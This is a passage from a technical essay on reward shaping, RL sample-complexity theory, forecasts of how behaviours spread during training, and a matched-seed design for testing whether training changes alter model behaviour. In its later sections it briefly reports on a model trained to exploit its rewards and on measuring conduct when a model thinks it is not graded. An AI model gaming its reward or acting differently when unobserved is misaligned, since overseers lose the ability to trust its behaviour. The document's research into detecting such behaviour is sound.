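In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved such a bound for a learner that starts with a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value. The estimate may be too low, but the optimal value must not exceed βṼ for some factor β. The learner, UCBVI-Shaped, is tabular and adds a bonus, scaled by Ṽ, for actions it has rarely tried. It also caps its own value estimates at βṼ.

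The cap lets the learner ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the current state has an optimal value of 0.8, and an action with no immediate reward leads to a state where Ṽ = 0.5. With β = 1.5, that action is worth at most 0.75, so the learner soon abandons it, along with every state it could reach only that way. With β = 1.9, the cap is 0.95, which is above 0.8, so the learner has to keep exploring. The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. If the cap rules out half the states in a maze, the learner needs about half as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall.

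In simulated mazes, the method helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor and could rule out one direction. It helped less in a corridor where all exploration led the same way. The mazes were small and the learners were tabular. The theory does not cover ordinary potential-based shaping, because the method uses Ṽ in bonuses and caps instead of in the reward. The theory also depends on β. If the true value of a state on the best route exceeds the cap, the learner may rule out that route permanently.

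Shaping alone may not solve exploration. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a task whose size depends on two lengths, n₁ and n₂, and a shaping reward that the agent learns during training. Without shaping or an exploration bonus, the expected amount of training needed is at least 2^n₁ − 1. With shaping alone, it is still at least 2^(n₁−1), because the shaping reward contains no useful information until the agent has succeeded once. A bonus alone reduces it to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and the two together reduce it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both lengths are 20, these figures are about a million, half a million, 840 and 42.

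Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked which theory predicts how long deep reinforcement learning takes in practice. They built complete tables for 155 deterministic environments from Atari, the Procgen games and the MiniGrid puzzles, and trained PPO and DQN on each for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

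In about two thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy. PPO succeeded in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the other 51. The *effective horizon* H generalises this property by measuring how many steps ahead a planner must search exhaustively, with an allowance for the number of random playouts it needs to evaluate each position. A simple algorithm based on this search needs T²Aᴴ steps, where T is the length of an episode and A is the number of actions.

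For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ from the worst-case formula. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the better bound is more than 100 times too high. Across environments, though, the bound ranked difficulty well. Its correlation with actual training time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN.

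The effective horizon, H, also explains how shaping can change training time without changing the optimal policy. H is about as long as the episode when a single sequence of actions earns a reward at the end, and close to 1 when every correct action is rewarded immediately. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments and report that H captured the change in training time. Three of the four rival bounds do not depend on the reward function, so they predict no change.

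This first version's definition of success is weak for a safety claim, since it counts the steps needed for a 50% chance of an optimal policy. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), uses the form a safety claim needs by counting the steps after which the policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. It proves such bounds for SQIRL, an algorithm that explores at random and then fits a neural network or another model to the results. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

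That similarity is evidence about PPO and DQN, but the proof covers only SQIRL. To calculate the effective horizon, an engineer also needs a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for a conversation with a language model. The bound also depends on Δ, the gap in value between the best action and the best inferior one, and halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of samples. The gap excludes actions that tie for best, so even a fast, well-understood learner may do anything that the reward ignores.

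A newer approach for language models uses forecasts instead of proofs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward to predict how it spreads during reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a share p of responses and its average advantage is g higher than that of the other responses, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to 2gp(1 − p). The two-action learner followed the same equation. The forecasts were more accurate than ones based on initial frequency alone, and they needed only one constant, fitted to a single run.

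GRPO's normalisation makes g larger for rare behaviours. If one behaviour earns all the reward and the groups are very large, g is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the time the behaviour takes to rise from a probability of 0.001 to one half falls from 506 units to about 32. At a probability of 0.001, however, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no example of the behaviour and so contribute nothing. Soubki and colleagues note the extreme case in their table-based experiment, where a trait that no available action displays can neither spread nor decline. An engineer can forecast only behaviours that are common enough to measure, which may exclude the most serious failures.

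### A design for matched runs

Theory rarely supplies ε for a specific system, but an engineer can test directly whether an optimum-preserving change affects behaviour. The engineer trains a pair of runs that differ only in that change, with the same initial weights, data order and random seed, then repeats this with many seeds and analyses the difference within each pair. A second set of pairs that differ only in seed shows how much runs vary by chance.

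The engineer should fix the checkpoints before training, for example at 10%, 30%, 100% and 300% of the planned budget. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that rankings of algorithms at one amount of data do not carry over reliably to another, and that this has led a line of research to incorrect conclusions. Comparing runs at equal reward also helps. If one run merely learns faster, the two should behave alike when each first reaches, say, 90% of the maximum return. A difference at that point suggests a tie, different features or a broken condition.

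Return alone would miss most of the differences in the table of cases, so the behavioural measures should also include behaviour that the reward ignores, responses to misleading inputs, and conduct when the model has evidence that it is not being graded. Each measure needs a check that it can detect an effect. Højmark and colleagues, for example, trained three models to please the user, the grader or the company's leaders, and confirmed on short programming tasks that their method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also applied the method to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards, and the measured preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

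**Tolerance.** Before seeing any results, the engineer decides how large a difference would matter, such as two percentage points in the rate of some behaviour. The runs count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies within that tolerance. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small experiment will usually produce one whether or not the runs differ.

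**Number of seeds.** Suppose the difference within a pair varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Five pairs, the number of runs per setting in Müller and Kudenko's grid tests, give an interval of about ±4.8 points, which is too wide for a tolerance of two points. About 19 pairs give an interval of ±2, but this fits within the tolerance only if the average difference is almost exactly zero. An engineer who wants an 80% chance of confirming a true equivalence needs about 55 pairs. More test questions per model make each measurement more precise but do not replace seeds. The engineer should also report every run separately, since an average can hide a few runs that went badly wrong.

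Few developers can afford 55 pairs of runs with a large model. They can run the full design on small models and a few pairs at full scale, starting from a shared late checkpoint to save compute, but those few pairs can reveal only large differences. If a change fails the test at any checkpoint, the developer should treat the result as a new model and repeat its safety tests, regardless of what the theorem guarantees about the optimum.
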